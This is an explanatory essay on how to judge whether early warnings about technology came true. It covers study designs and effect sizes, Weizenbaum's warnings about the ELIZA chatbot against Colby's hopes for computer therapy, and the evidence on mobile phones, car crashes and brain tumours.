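# Which early warnings about social media, recommender systems, smartphones and chatbots proved right, and why

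## How to judge whether a warning came true

An early warning is a public or documented statement that a technology will cause a named harm, made before there is good evidence that it does. Such warnings about digital technology began in the 1960s with the first chatbot, a program that converses in text. People warned about mobile phones in the 1990s, recommender systems from about 2001, and social media from about 2009. Recommender systems are software that chooses and ranks what a user sees, usually by predicting what will hold attention. Some of the warnings were right and some were wrong, and nobody has yet checked others properly.

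### The parts of a warning

Here is an invented example of a warning: "Photo-sharing apps will make teenage girls depressed, because the girls will compare themselves with edited pictures, and within ten years clinics will treat twice as many of them." It has five parts: the harm (depression), who will suffer it (teenage girls), how it will happen (comparison with edited pictures), how large it will be (twice as many patients) and when it will happen (within ten years).

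Few real warnings contain all five. "These apps are bad for children" names the victims and little else, and its author deserves little credit for foresight because almost any later finding would fit it. A warning without a date can never be proved wrong. How the harm comes about matters because the remedy depends on it. If girls are unhappy because of edited pictures, a label on the pictures might help, but if they are unhappy because they are losing sleep, it will do nothing. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), the European Environment Agency's case histories of hazards such as asbestos and X-rays also cover when the first plausible warning came, where the knowledge came from and what argument supported it.

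### Who gives the warnings

Clinicians, such as psychiatrists, paediatricians and clinical psychologists, warn from their experience of treating patients. They may see a harm before any survey detects it, but they cannot tell from their patients how many other people use the same product without trouble. Technologists build or study the technology, and may foresee how a harm will come about without having met anyone who suffers it. Insiders are employees of the company concerned who have access to its data or research. Local experts, whatever their profession, know the place or community where people use the product. Social critics write about what technology does to society without treating patients or building products.

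Many people fit two of these labels. A psychiatrist on a chatbot company's staff is both a clinician and an insider. An engineer who leaves a social network and then criticizes it knows the company's data only up to the day of leaving. An academic psychologist who runs surveys but treats no patients is not a clinician, though a newspaper may call both "psychologists". The most useful rule is to sort warnings by their evidence. The staff psychiatrist's warning is an insider's if she cites the company's chat logs and a clinician's if she cites her own patients. Campaigners often pool the groups. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, for instance, groups clinicians with parents and teachers as eyewitnesses and counts their testimony as one of seven lines of evidence. Eyewitnesses can be good at identifying what the harm is and who suffers it, but they are poorly placed to judge its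 size.

### Four verdicts

A warning is borne out when the harm it predicted occurred in the group it named and good evidence ties that harm to the technology. It is partly borne out when the harm occurred but its size, cause or victims differed from the prediction. It is not borne out, or a false alarm, when researchers looked for the harm with adequate methods and found it absent or far smaller than predicted. It is still open when the evidence is too weak or the predicted date has not come. A missed harm is one that occurred without any prominent warning.

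A warning can be judged "not borne out" only if somebody has checked it, and in medicine often nobody has. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected side effects that researchers had found in databases of patient and doctor reports. They found no later study that confirmed any of them, and only one that pointed the other way. In earlier work on 63 published case reports, 52 had still not been evaluated in detail almost six years later. Even true warnings can take a long time to confirm. In 1963 doctors reported a heart attack in a woman taking the contraceptive pill. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, reports that verification took seven years and general acceptance thirteen, so anyone judging the warning in 1968 would have had to call it still open.

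A warning can also be right about the kind of harm and wrong about its size. In 2004, when Facebook was new, one critic might have predicted that it would worsen students' mental health, and another that it would be the main cause of a wave of severe depression. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges did worsen students' mental health. They also estimated, on what they call relatively strong assumptions, that it accounts for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. On that evidence, the first warning was borne out and the second only partly. Whether a warning that overstated the harm counts as partly borne out is a matter of degree. It was still worth giving if a quarter of the predicted harm occurred, but hardly if only a hundredth did.

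### What each kind of study can show

Suppose the claim is that social media makes teenagers depressed. The simplest test is to survey several thousand teenagers once about how much they use it and how they feel. If the heavy users are sadder, social media may have made them sad, sad teenagers may turn to their phones, or trouble at home may lead to both. Researchers can rarely tell which is true from a single survey, because it only shows a correlation. Collected cases are even weaker evidence unless someone compares them with the base rate, which is how common the problem is in the whole population. Venning gives the example of hair loss in women on the pill. Further reports came in after 1963, but hair loss is common anyway, so the reports didn't settle whether the pill caused it.

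A study over time questions the same people repeatedly. Researchers can then test whether teenagers who generally use social media more are generally more depressed and, separately, whether a teenager's mood drops after a year in which their own use rose. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, published in 2025, used four yearly measurements and found no link of the first kind (the estimate was −0.01, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.02). Studies over time can also find that two things each predict the other. Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026) reported this for emotional symptoms and problematic use, which is not the same as hours of use, in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms*. The weakness of such studies is that something else that changed for the child in the same year, such as a new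 school, could explain the result.

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) ran two large trials before the 2020 American election. Some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a comparison group left for only the first week. Relative to the comparison group, people who left for six weeks improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

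Those figures are effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the normal spread between people:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the average person in the group with better scores does better than about 58 percent of the other group. An effect of 0.06 gives about 52 percent, and no effect gives 50.

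Trials also have weaknesses. Braghieri and colleagues point out that participants in earlier trials knew they were cutting down, were paid to do it and sometimes answered daily messages about their feelings, any of which could change what they reported. One trial included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102. A student who quits alone also still has friends who use the platform, so such a trial doesn't measure the effect of a whole group quitting.

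A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or place instead of random assignment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages until the general public could join in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues collected the opening dates for 775 colleges and matched them with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. In outline, their estimate is one subtraction:

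effect = (change at colleges that gained Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still waiting)

This removes the effects of fixed differences between colleges and of anything that hit all students alike, such as a recession. It assumes that, without Facebook, mental health at both sets of colleges would have moved in parallel. Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The economists put that at about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, or a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The evidence favoured unflattering comparison with other students as the explanation over disruptive internet use. The study covers only college students and the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, before many of its later features. American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study finds evidence of Facebook’s negative impact on mental health* explains that nobody can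 repeat the study because billions of people now use many networks at once.

Researchers disagree about how much weight trials deserve relative to other evidence. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) observe that surveys and similar studies often find worrying links, while trials find small, conflicting or null effects. Reviewers, they say, tend to side with the trials and call the worries overstated, but trials have limits too. One important limit is that trials can miss rare harms. If a chatbot triggered a breakdown in one user in 10,000 (an invented figure), a trial that gave it to 2,000 people would probably contain no cases, and its average effect would be close to zero. A small average can also hide a larger effect on some people. For example, the Facebook effect was strongest among students whose age, sex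 and similar traits suggested they were most at risk.

### Why a jury's verdict is different evidence

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, note that her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), counts a factor as substantial if a reasonable person would think it helped to bring about the harm. A remote or trivial factor is not enough, but a substantial one need not be the only cause. According to one ruling in the accompanying notes, even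 "a very minor force that does cause harm" qualifies. The plaintiff has to show that this is more likely than not, a much lower standard of proof than researchers use. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree, according to the Daily Herald, and MLex, citing the plaintiff's lawyers, reported a split of ten to two.

The jurors also had a narrower question to answer than researchers do. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) reads: "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" They answered yes, but their answer doesn't show how many other users were harmed, or how badly. The case is not over, either. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by July Meta had appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

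A settlement is even weaker evidence. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) reports that all four companies in the next Los Angeles case settled with two teenagers on confidential terms. A critic of Snap, the owner of Snapchat, thinks the company feared what its internal documents would reveal, but it may have wanted to avoid the risk of losing. Trials do give researchers access to internal documents they seldom see otherwise.

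Legal and scientific findings can therefore differ without either being mistaken. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest blamed "depression and the negative effects of online content" while scientists were still debating whether digital technologies do harm. The inquest concerned one girl and the material she had seen, whereas the scientists were arguing about whole populations. Orben and Matias reasonably want researchers to start testing remedies before the causal argument is over, but whether to act on a warning is a separate question from whether it came true.

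### Hindsight and famous successes

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. *Postdiction* cites President Nixon's surprise visit to China, after which people overestimated how well they had predicted the renewal of relations between the two countries. The bias is well documented, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* repeats a count of more than 800 articles on it, but it doesn't always take the same form. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. The memory error is the one to guard against when judging warnings, so a warning a psychiatrist published in 2012 is much better evidence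 than the same psychiatrist's recollection in 2026 of having been worried.

The choice of which warnings to examine biases the result at least as much. People retell the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so a collection of famous warnings makes the people who gave warnings look more reliable than they were. Loke and colleagues describe two tests of a statistical method for spotting drug side effects in databases of reports. The method agreed well with later studies when researchers chose 15 side effects already known to be real, but only weakly when a team picked drugs at random.

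Venning, a medical officer at Britain's health department, avoided this problem by collecting every first report of a suspected side effect that he could find in four medical journals from 1963, famous or not, and checking 18 years later whether each had proved right. Warnings about phones and chatbots are scattered across books, interviews, testimony and leaked memos, so any count of them depends on who collected them. False alarms are the most likely to be left out, though the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on them.

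### Two ways to count

In an invented example, experts give 40 warnings about new technologies, each about a different harm. Ten serious harms occur, and the experts had warned of eight of them.

| | Harm occurred | Harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody warned | 2 | no count possible |

Eight of the 40 warnings were right (20 percent), and they predicted eight of the 10 harms (80 percent). A company judging how likely a new warning is to be true needs the first figure, while a government deciding whether listening to such people would catch most future harms needs the second. A historian who starts from the 10 harms and works backwards will find that someone predicted eight of them and was ignored, but will never come across the 32 false alarms.

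Giving more warnings can also raise the share of harms foretold while lowering the share of warnings that prove right. If the experts gave 40 more warnings, and these included the last two harms, they would have foretold every harm, but only 10 of their 80 warnings, or 12.5 percent, would be right.

Medicine has figures on how often early warnings prove right and on how real harms were first noticed. Of 52 first reports of suspected drug reactions from 1963, five were deliberate studies and 47 were essentially anecdotes, often about a single patient. In 1982, Venning judged 35 of the 47 anecdotes correct. But 28 of those had been convincing from the start, for instance because the symptoms came back when the patient took the drug again. Of the 19 that were not convincing at the time, later evidence verified seven. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (Venning, 1983) traced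 18 important drug reactions back to their discovery and found that the first alert had almost always been an anecdote.

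## 1966 to 1976: the first chatbot, its worried inventor and a hopeful psychiatrist

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. Users typed a sentence in ordinary English on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe computer, and the typewriter printed a reply. Within ten years Weizenbaum saw the program as evidence of a danger. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, thought such programs could treat patients.

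### How the DOCTOR script worked

ELIZA took its rules of conversation from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases a patient's remarks as questions. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that he chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose.

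In the published sample conversation, a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The script, which Weizenbaum printed as an appendix, explains how. The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a list of keywords. It found none before the comma, so it dropped "Well". It swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you". "My" was also a keyword with several patterns attached. The program first tried a pattern that required a family word such as "mother" after "your", and that failed because "boyfriend" was not on the family list. The next pattern required only the word "your":

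(0 YOUR 0) → YOUR 3

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The 3 stands for the third piece of the sentence, which here is "boyfriend made you come here".

If a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranked "I", so "I know everybody laughed at me" could produce the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". Only four words triggered the program's sympathetic replies: "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick". "I am depressed" could produce "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". Under the printed rules, the first reply to "I am heartbroken" would have been "Is it because you are heartbroken that you came to me".

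The last reply in the sample looks the most insightful, but the program printed it after finding no keyword in the user's message. The user has been talking about her father and types one word, "Bullies". The program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. When a message contained no keyword, the program sometimes printed a question that it had made earlier from a sentence containing "my" and stored. If it had nothing stored, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

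The sample conversation fairly represents what the program could do. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers restored the original code, gave it the 1966 script and got the published replies in all but two places. The sample is less reliable as a record of how any one person reacted. Berry and Ciston (2024) found earlier versions in the MIT archives, including one from March 1965 in which the woman hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in the published version. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

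### What Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, 1967 and 1976

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He wrote that the program showed how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding, which might lead people to trust its judgment too. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote, referring to the growing number of important decisions that people based on computer output. He did not mention delusions or emotional attachment. People often retell his later, broader alarm as if he had published it with the program.

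Weizenbaum had distrusted such illusions even before ELIZA. In a 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku, he wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people for a time (Shrager, 2024, *ELIZA Reinterpreted*).

Weizenbaum first published the famous story about his secretary in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), a year after the ELIZA paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He told the story to show how well the program kept up its illusion. In the same paper he dismissed, on purely technical grounds, Colby's plan to use such programs with real patients. He wrote that unsolved computing problems would delay the plan for a very long time, and that psychotherapy was not his field.

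Weizenbaum made the secretary's story part of a warning in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage that Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. According to IEEE Spectrum, students and colleagues confided in the program about their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy with it after he explained how it worked.

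The secretary's request is fairly good evidence, because Weizenbaum published it soon after it happened, before he had a warning to support. His account of being startled is weaker evidence, because he wrote it ten years later, after he had turned against much of his field. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum had very likely already seen people talk intimately to ELIZA by 1966, but he infers this mainly from Weizenbaum's remark that few programs had a greater need to be explained away.

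### The warning of 1976

The book's empirical claim is that "extremely short exposures" to a relatively simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Its moral claim, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, is that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. Among the tasks that grew out of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy, and he later called computerized psychiatry "an obscene idea".

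Evidence can test the empirical claim but cannot settle the moral one, because Weizenbaum meant it to hold even if the machines worked. He also made a narrower moral argument that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. That argument would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer, so a reader who accepts only this narrower version has no objection in principle to a machine therapist.

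### Colby's case for computer therapy

Colby wanted to ease a shortage of therapists. At the big state psychiatric hospital where he had worked, few patients saw a therapist as often as once a month, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*. In February 1966, a month after Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) presented another program, to which people could type whatever they liked. Colby and his colleagues argued that because many people could share a computer, a system designed for the purpose could handle "several hundred patients an hour" (quoted by eMHIC, a digital mental health organization). They expected therapists to help design and run the system, not to be replaced by it.

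The case for a therapy program is strongest when the alternative is no treatment. A program much worse than a good therapist might still help someone who would otherwise wait a month for a conversation. Colby responded in 1967 to the charge that machines would dehumanize patients. He said that herding thousands of patients into hospitals already dehumanized them, and that computers might help to reverse this. Some people may also speak more freely to a machine. The introduction to McCorduck's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* mentions research in which people revealed more about their health to computers than to doctors, because they did not feel judged.

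Others outside psychiatry liked the idea. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined networks of therapy terminals, like large telephone booths, where a session would cost a few dollars. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in a harsh review of Weizenbaum's book that computer psychotherapy "would be moral if it would cure people".

McCarthy's "if" was the weakest part of the case. Colby had learned from his years on the wards how many patients went without treatment, but not whether typing to a computer would make them better. His 1966 paper was a preliminary communication, and no trial had shown a benefit. The large scale was also a risk, because a program that gave bad advice could give it to several hundred patients an hour.

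Weizenbaum and McCarthy would have disagreed even about a program that worked. McCarthy saw therapy as a means of making people well and accepted anything that did so. Weizenbaum, according to 99% Invisible, thought that work requiring human compassion should stay with humans. On his view, a patient who recovered after talking to a machine would still have missed something that therapy ought to include. This position is coherent but much easier to hold when human therapists are available. Its defenders can also make the practical argument that if governments accept chatbots as a substitute, they may stop trying to provide enough therapists.

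In this first dispute, the warning came from the technologist, Weizenbaum, who was suspicious of the program because he knew how it worked. Colby, a clinician who knew how many patients lacked care, was hopeful and promoted the product. Not all clinicians agreed with Colby. In a 1972 interview cited by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum recalled that many psychiatrists around Boston were "instant converts", but that a group at Massachusetts General Hospital was cautious and helped him resist the others.

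### Which parts came true

Weizenbaum was right that people readily credit a simple program with understanding. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition, the tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that computers string together.

He was also right that people can become emotionally involved with a program while knowing what it is. Woebot, a later mental health chatbot, had a robot avatar and was never presented as human, but its founder told 99% Invisible that users formed emotional connections with it. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* cites a head of safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, who described a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with the product's voice mode, though she must have known it was a program. Many users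 have since become attached to companion chatbots, although he gave no figure for how many people would be affected.

Delusion is a much stronger claim, because psychiatrists generally use the word for a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. By Weizenbaum's own account, his secretary had no false belief about the program, and she may simply have disliked typing private thoughts in front of her employer. The subjects who took ELIZA for a human were mistaken, but in 1966 hardly anyone had seen a machine hold a conversation, so it was reasonable to guess that a person was replying from another typewriter. Shrager argues that the illusion depends on the normal way people find meaning in what they hear, not on an abnormal error.

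Weizenbaum's instructions may have encouraged the intimacy too. In 1967 he wrote that new users were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave the role. Someone who typed a confession was therefore partly following instructions. 99% Invisible raises a similar objection, that people who talk to chatbots may be playing rather than deceived.

The claim about delusion is therefore unproven at best. Smithsonian magazine mentions recent reports of delusional thinking among chatbot users, some with no history of mental illness. But modern chatbots are far more capable than ELIZA, so such cases would not confirm that a few minutes with a simple program can cause delusional thinking in ordinary people.

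### Why a few users could not give a rate

Weizenbaum was unusually well placed to find out how the effect arises. He had written every rule himself, so he knew that the program understood nothing and that any understanding a user perceived had to come from the user. One clear case was enough to show that a person can know this and still treat the program as a confidant.

Weizenbaum published no count of everyone who tried ELIZA, including those who quickly lost interest, so the share of users who became attached or deluded can't be calculated. If he had watched 20 people and three had become attached (both figures are invented), the rate would be 15 percent, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. If none of the 20 had become deluded, the true rate of delusion could still plausibly be as high as about 17 percent. Many of his users were also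 students and colleagues at MIT, so they did not resemble the general public.

He also needed a comparison, because people confide in diaries and in strangers on trains. An intimate sentence typed to ELIZA doesn't show that the program caused the person to confide. He could have asked one group to type to ELIZA and another to type the same kind of thing on a blank page, then asked both groups a week later what they believed and how they felt.

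In 1966 Weizenbaum proposed an experiment that would make the program's replies gradually worse to find out when people stopped believing in it. He also asked what people would come to believe about a machine if they knew from the start that it was one. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum drafted a detailed outline of such studies but never carried them out. The Massachusetts General group used ELIZA to study conversation in general. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in how people made sense of a chatbot's replies, but he never published his work on ELIZA. Research on the question seems to have stopped there. In 1977 a magazine printed a version of ELIZA short enough for hobbyists to type into their home computers, and the program spread to far more people than Weizenbaum had watched use it.

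## 1990s to 2026: mobile phones, from car crashes and brain tumours to sleep and school

Mobile phone companies recorded every call for billing, whereas Weizenbaum kept no count of the people who used ELIZA. In the 1990s, the two main warnings about mobile phones were that drivers who used them would crash and that their radio waves would cause brain tumours. Good evidence for the first arrived within a few years, but three decades of research have not confirmed the second. After smartphones appeared, paediatricians warned about sleep, a Google employee about attention, and teachers about learning.

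### Crashes: each driver compared with himself

By the mid-1990s Brazil, Israel and Australia had laws against using a mobile phone while driving, though the evidence was thin. Simulator research suggested that phone use impaired some aspects of driving, while industry-sponsored surveys had found no added risk.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, used a case-crossover design, which compares each driver with himself at another time. Age, eyesight and temperament therefore stay the same. Comparing drivers who own phones with drivers who don't would prove little, because the owners might drive more, or more recklessly.

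The two researchers, a doctor and a statistician in Toronto, approached 5,890 drivers who had reported a collision that caused substantial damage but no injury. Of these, 1,064 said they had a mobile phone, and 699 both agreed to take part and had phone bills that the researchers could find. For each driver the researchers checked two periods: the ten minutes before the crash and the same ten minutes on the previous day. They found that 170 drivers had used the phone just before the crash, 37 had used it in the matching period the day before, and 13 had done both. The 13 reveal nothing about risk, because their phone use was the same on both days. Without them the sum is:

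crude relative risk = (170 − 13) / (37 − 13) = 157 / 24 ≈ 6.5

That figure is too high. In a pilot survey, 35 of 100 drivers had not been driving at the matching time on the previous day, which would make calls at the wheel look rarer than they usually were. The researchers corrected for this by dividing by about 1.5 (1/0.65), which gave 4.3, with a plausible range from 3.0 to 6.5. A driver was therefore about four times as likely to crash while using a phone, roughly the same increase as from driving at the legal alcohol limit.

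The timing of the calls supports the view that phone use caused crashes. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the crash and only 1.3 for calls more than 15 minutes before it. But Redelmeier and Tibshirani pointed out that a stressful day could make someone both phone more and drive worse. They also found no sign that hands-free phones were safer, which suggests that the conversation itself distracts drivers. Several countries nevertheless restricted only hand-held phones.

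An experiment can rule out a stressful day as the cause of both the calls and the crashes. In *A Comparison of the Cell Phone Driver and the Drunk Driver*, Strayer, Drews and Crouch (2006) tested 40 adults in a driving simulator, sometimes talking on a phone and sometimes at the American legal alcohol limit. The drivers braked late and had three rear-end collisions while on the phone, but had none after drinking, though they drove more aggressively. The Toronto study had not included injured drivers, so McEvoy and colleagues (2005) applied its design to 456 drivers in Perth, Australia, in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*. They also found that phone use was associated with about four times the risk of a crash.

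The best challenge to the figure of four is an economics paper, *Driving under the (Cellular) Influence* (Bhargava and Pathania, 2013). Many American phone plans once made calls cheaper after 9 p.m. on weekdays. Bhargava and Pathania found that calls rose by about 7 percent at that moment but crashes did not. Their estimate rules out a rise in crashes of more than 0.9 percent, which is less than earlier studies implied. Drivers may compensate by slowing down, or the earlier studies may have overstated the danger of talking on the phone.

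Texting takes drivers' eyes off the road. Dingus and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, used cameras in the cars of more than 3,500 Americans. Compared with alert, sober and attentive driving, talking on a hand-held phone roughly doubled the risk of a crash, and texting raised it about sixfold. Official death counts are much less precise. The American road safety agency counted 3,275 deaths in crashes involving distraction in 2023. Police typically record phone use in only about one in eight fatal distraction crashes, but they probably miss many cases because drivers seldom admit to texting.

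The warning that mobile phones would cause car crashes proved right. It is still uncertain how much danger comes from just talking on the phone, but few people who gave the warning had said how large the danger would be.

### Brain tumours: what patients remember

Lennart Hardell, a Swedish oncologist, had served on a committee that examined whether power lines cause cancer, and he was planning a study of brain tumours among electronics workers. When an American lawsuit attracted attention by claiming that a phone had caused a woman's fatal tumour, his group added questions about mobile phones.

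Hardell's group ran case-control studies. Such a study starts with people who already have a disease, finds similar people who don't, and asks both groups about their past. Researchers summarise the answers as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (patients who used phones / patients who did not) / (controls who used phones / controls who did not)

A ratio of 1 means no link. For a rare disease, a ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk.

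The first study, published in 1999, compared 209 patients with 425 controls and found no overall link. Two larger studies of people diagnosed between 1997 and 2003 found one. Combined with a later study of patients who had died, they gave an odds ratio for glioma, a common type of malignant brain tumour, of 1.3 among all mobile phone users and 2.5 among those who had started more than ten years before. Among these long-term users, the ratio was 2.9 for tumours on the side of the head where they normally held the phone. In *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, Hardell, Carlberg and Gee defend these results and present them as grounds for precaution.

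The main weakness is recall bias, which occurs when patients remember the past differently from healthy people. Someone with a brain tumour has usually searched for a reason, and may have read that phones are one. Suppose that there are 100 patients and 100 controls, and that 20 people in each group really were heavy users. The true odds ratio is 1. If five patients who were moderate users now remember being heavy users, the ratio becomes (25/75) / (20/80), or 1.33. So a false memory in one patient out of 20 is enough to produce a result the size of the group's overall finding. (These figures are invented.)

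Hardell's group had answers to some of this. About nine in ten of the people they contacted took part, so refusals could not easily explain the result. They asked people by questionnaire, phone and letter which ear they held the phone to, and the answers agreed well. But each person was answering from memory every time, so the agreement shows only that people were consistent. When critics objected that the group had left out patients who had died, it sent questionnaires to their relatives and found a raised risk among those patients too. But the relatives probably knew even less than the patients did about how many minutes a day they had spent on the phone ten years earlier.

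A second large case-control study, Interphone, ran in 13 countries and cost nearly €20 million, of which industry paid €5.5 million. Some of its national results implied that phones protect people from brain tumours, which hardly anyone believes, a sign that the method was flawed. In some countries only about half of the patients and 40 percent of the controls agreed to take part, and if phone users were more willing to volunteer as controls, phones would look protective. The heaviest users, with at least 1,640 hours of calls, had an odds ratio for glioma of 1.40. The researchers disagreed so deeply about what this meant that the combined results came out four years late, in 2010. They reported "suggestions of an increased risk" but warned that biases and errors prevented a causal interpretation.

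In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the radio waves from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic". The category describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. IARC uses it when there is some evidence of a link but chance or bias could explain it. It had put the magnetic fields of power lines in the same category nine years earlier.

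The European Environment Agency had given its own guarded warning in 2007. In 2009 it called the evidence of a cancer risk "still very limited, and much contested", but stronger than before, and advised people to keep phones away from their heads by texting or using a hands-free set. The agency was addressing cancer, not traffic, but its advice shows how a precaution against a doubtful harm can increase a real one. Texting while driving is dangerous, and using a hands-free set does little to reduce the risk of a crash.

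### What came after 2011

Hardell's side became more certain. *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk*, his group's 2017 paper, concludes that "glioma is caused by RF [radiofrequency] radiation". Most of the new evidence from human studies has pointed against that conclusion.

In a cohort study, people report their phone use before any of them is ill, so a later diagnosis can't distort their answers. For *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (2024), Feychting, Schüz and colleagues followed more than 264,000 people in five European countries for a median of seven years, and used phone company records to correct the reported use. Participants developed 149 gliomas, and the risk did not rise with hours of calls. Among the tenth of users with the most hours, the risk was 1.07 times that of the comparison group, with a plausible range from 0.62 to 1.86. That is hard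 to reconcile with Hardell's higher ratios, though with so few tumours the study cannot rule out a modest risk to the heaviest users. Maria Feychting had criticised Hardell's work since 1999, so she was not a neutral party, but her study's design removes the distortion that both sides had argued about.

Cancer registries provide a check that needs nobody's memory. If phones raise the risk of glioma, the number of cases should have risen as phones spread:

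expected rise in cases = (share of people exposed) × (relative risk − 1)

Hardell's group found that people who had used mobile phones for more than ten years had 2.5 times the normal risk of glioma. If that is right and half the population has used phones for that long, there should be 75 percent more gliomas. Zhang and Muscat (2025), in *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, found that the rate of malignant brain tumours among American adolescents and adults fell by 0.6 percent a year between 2000 and 2021, or about 12 percent in all. Australia has had no rise in brain cancer either, according to Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (2026).

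Hardell and colleagues had argued in advance that such figures have limited value, because some other cause of brain tumours might be declining at the same time. That is implausible for a large risk, since the other cause would have to decline by just enough to hide it in several countries. Their argument about time is better, because solid tumours can take 15 to 45 years to appear, so registries can't yet show the effects of 40 years of phone use. But Hardell's own studies reported a large risk after only ten years, which can already be checked against registry data. The German radiation protection office, BfS, notes that early mobile phone users held the phone to the ear, which exposed their heads to comparatively high levels of radiation. Any harm should have appeared in those users first.

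The WHO commissioned 12 reviews of radio waves and health. Karipidis and colleagues published the one on human cancer in 2024. They combined 63 studies and put the relative risk of glioma among mobile phone users at 1.01. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, a study of Spanish registries, summarises the review as finding, with moderate certainty, that phone use likely does not increase the risk of glioma or meningioma in adults, or of brain tumours in children.

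Animal studies are now the best argument for a cancer risk. The US National Toxicology Program had found more brain gliomas and rare heart tumours in male rats that it exposed to very strong radio waves. In 2025 another of the WHO-commissioned reviews, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, rated the evidence for both tumours in animals as "high certainty". The Australian radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, replied that the effects occurred in a very small subset of the studies and did not change its advice. German government scientists listed errors in the review in a critique covered by ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026). They also objected that the review departed from its published plan by not combining the results statistically.

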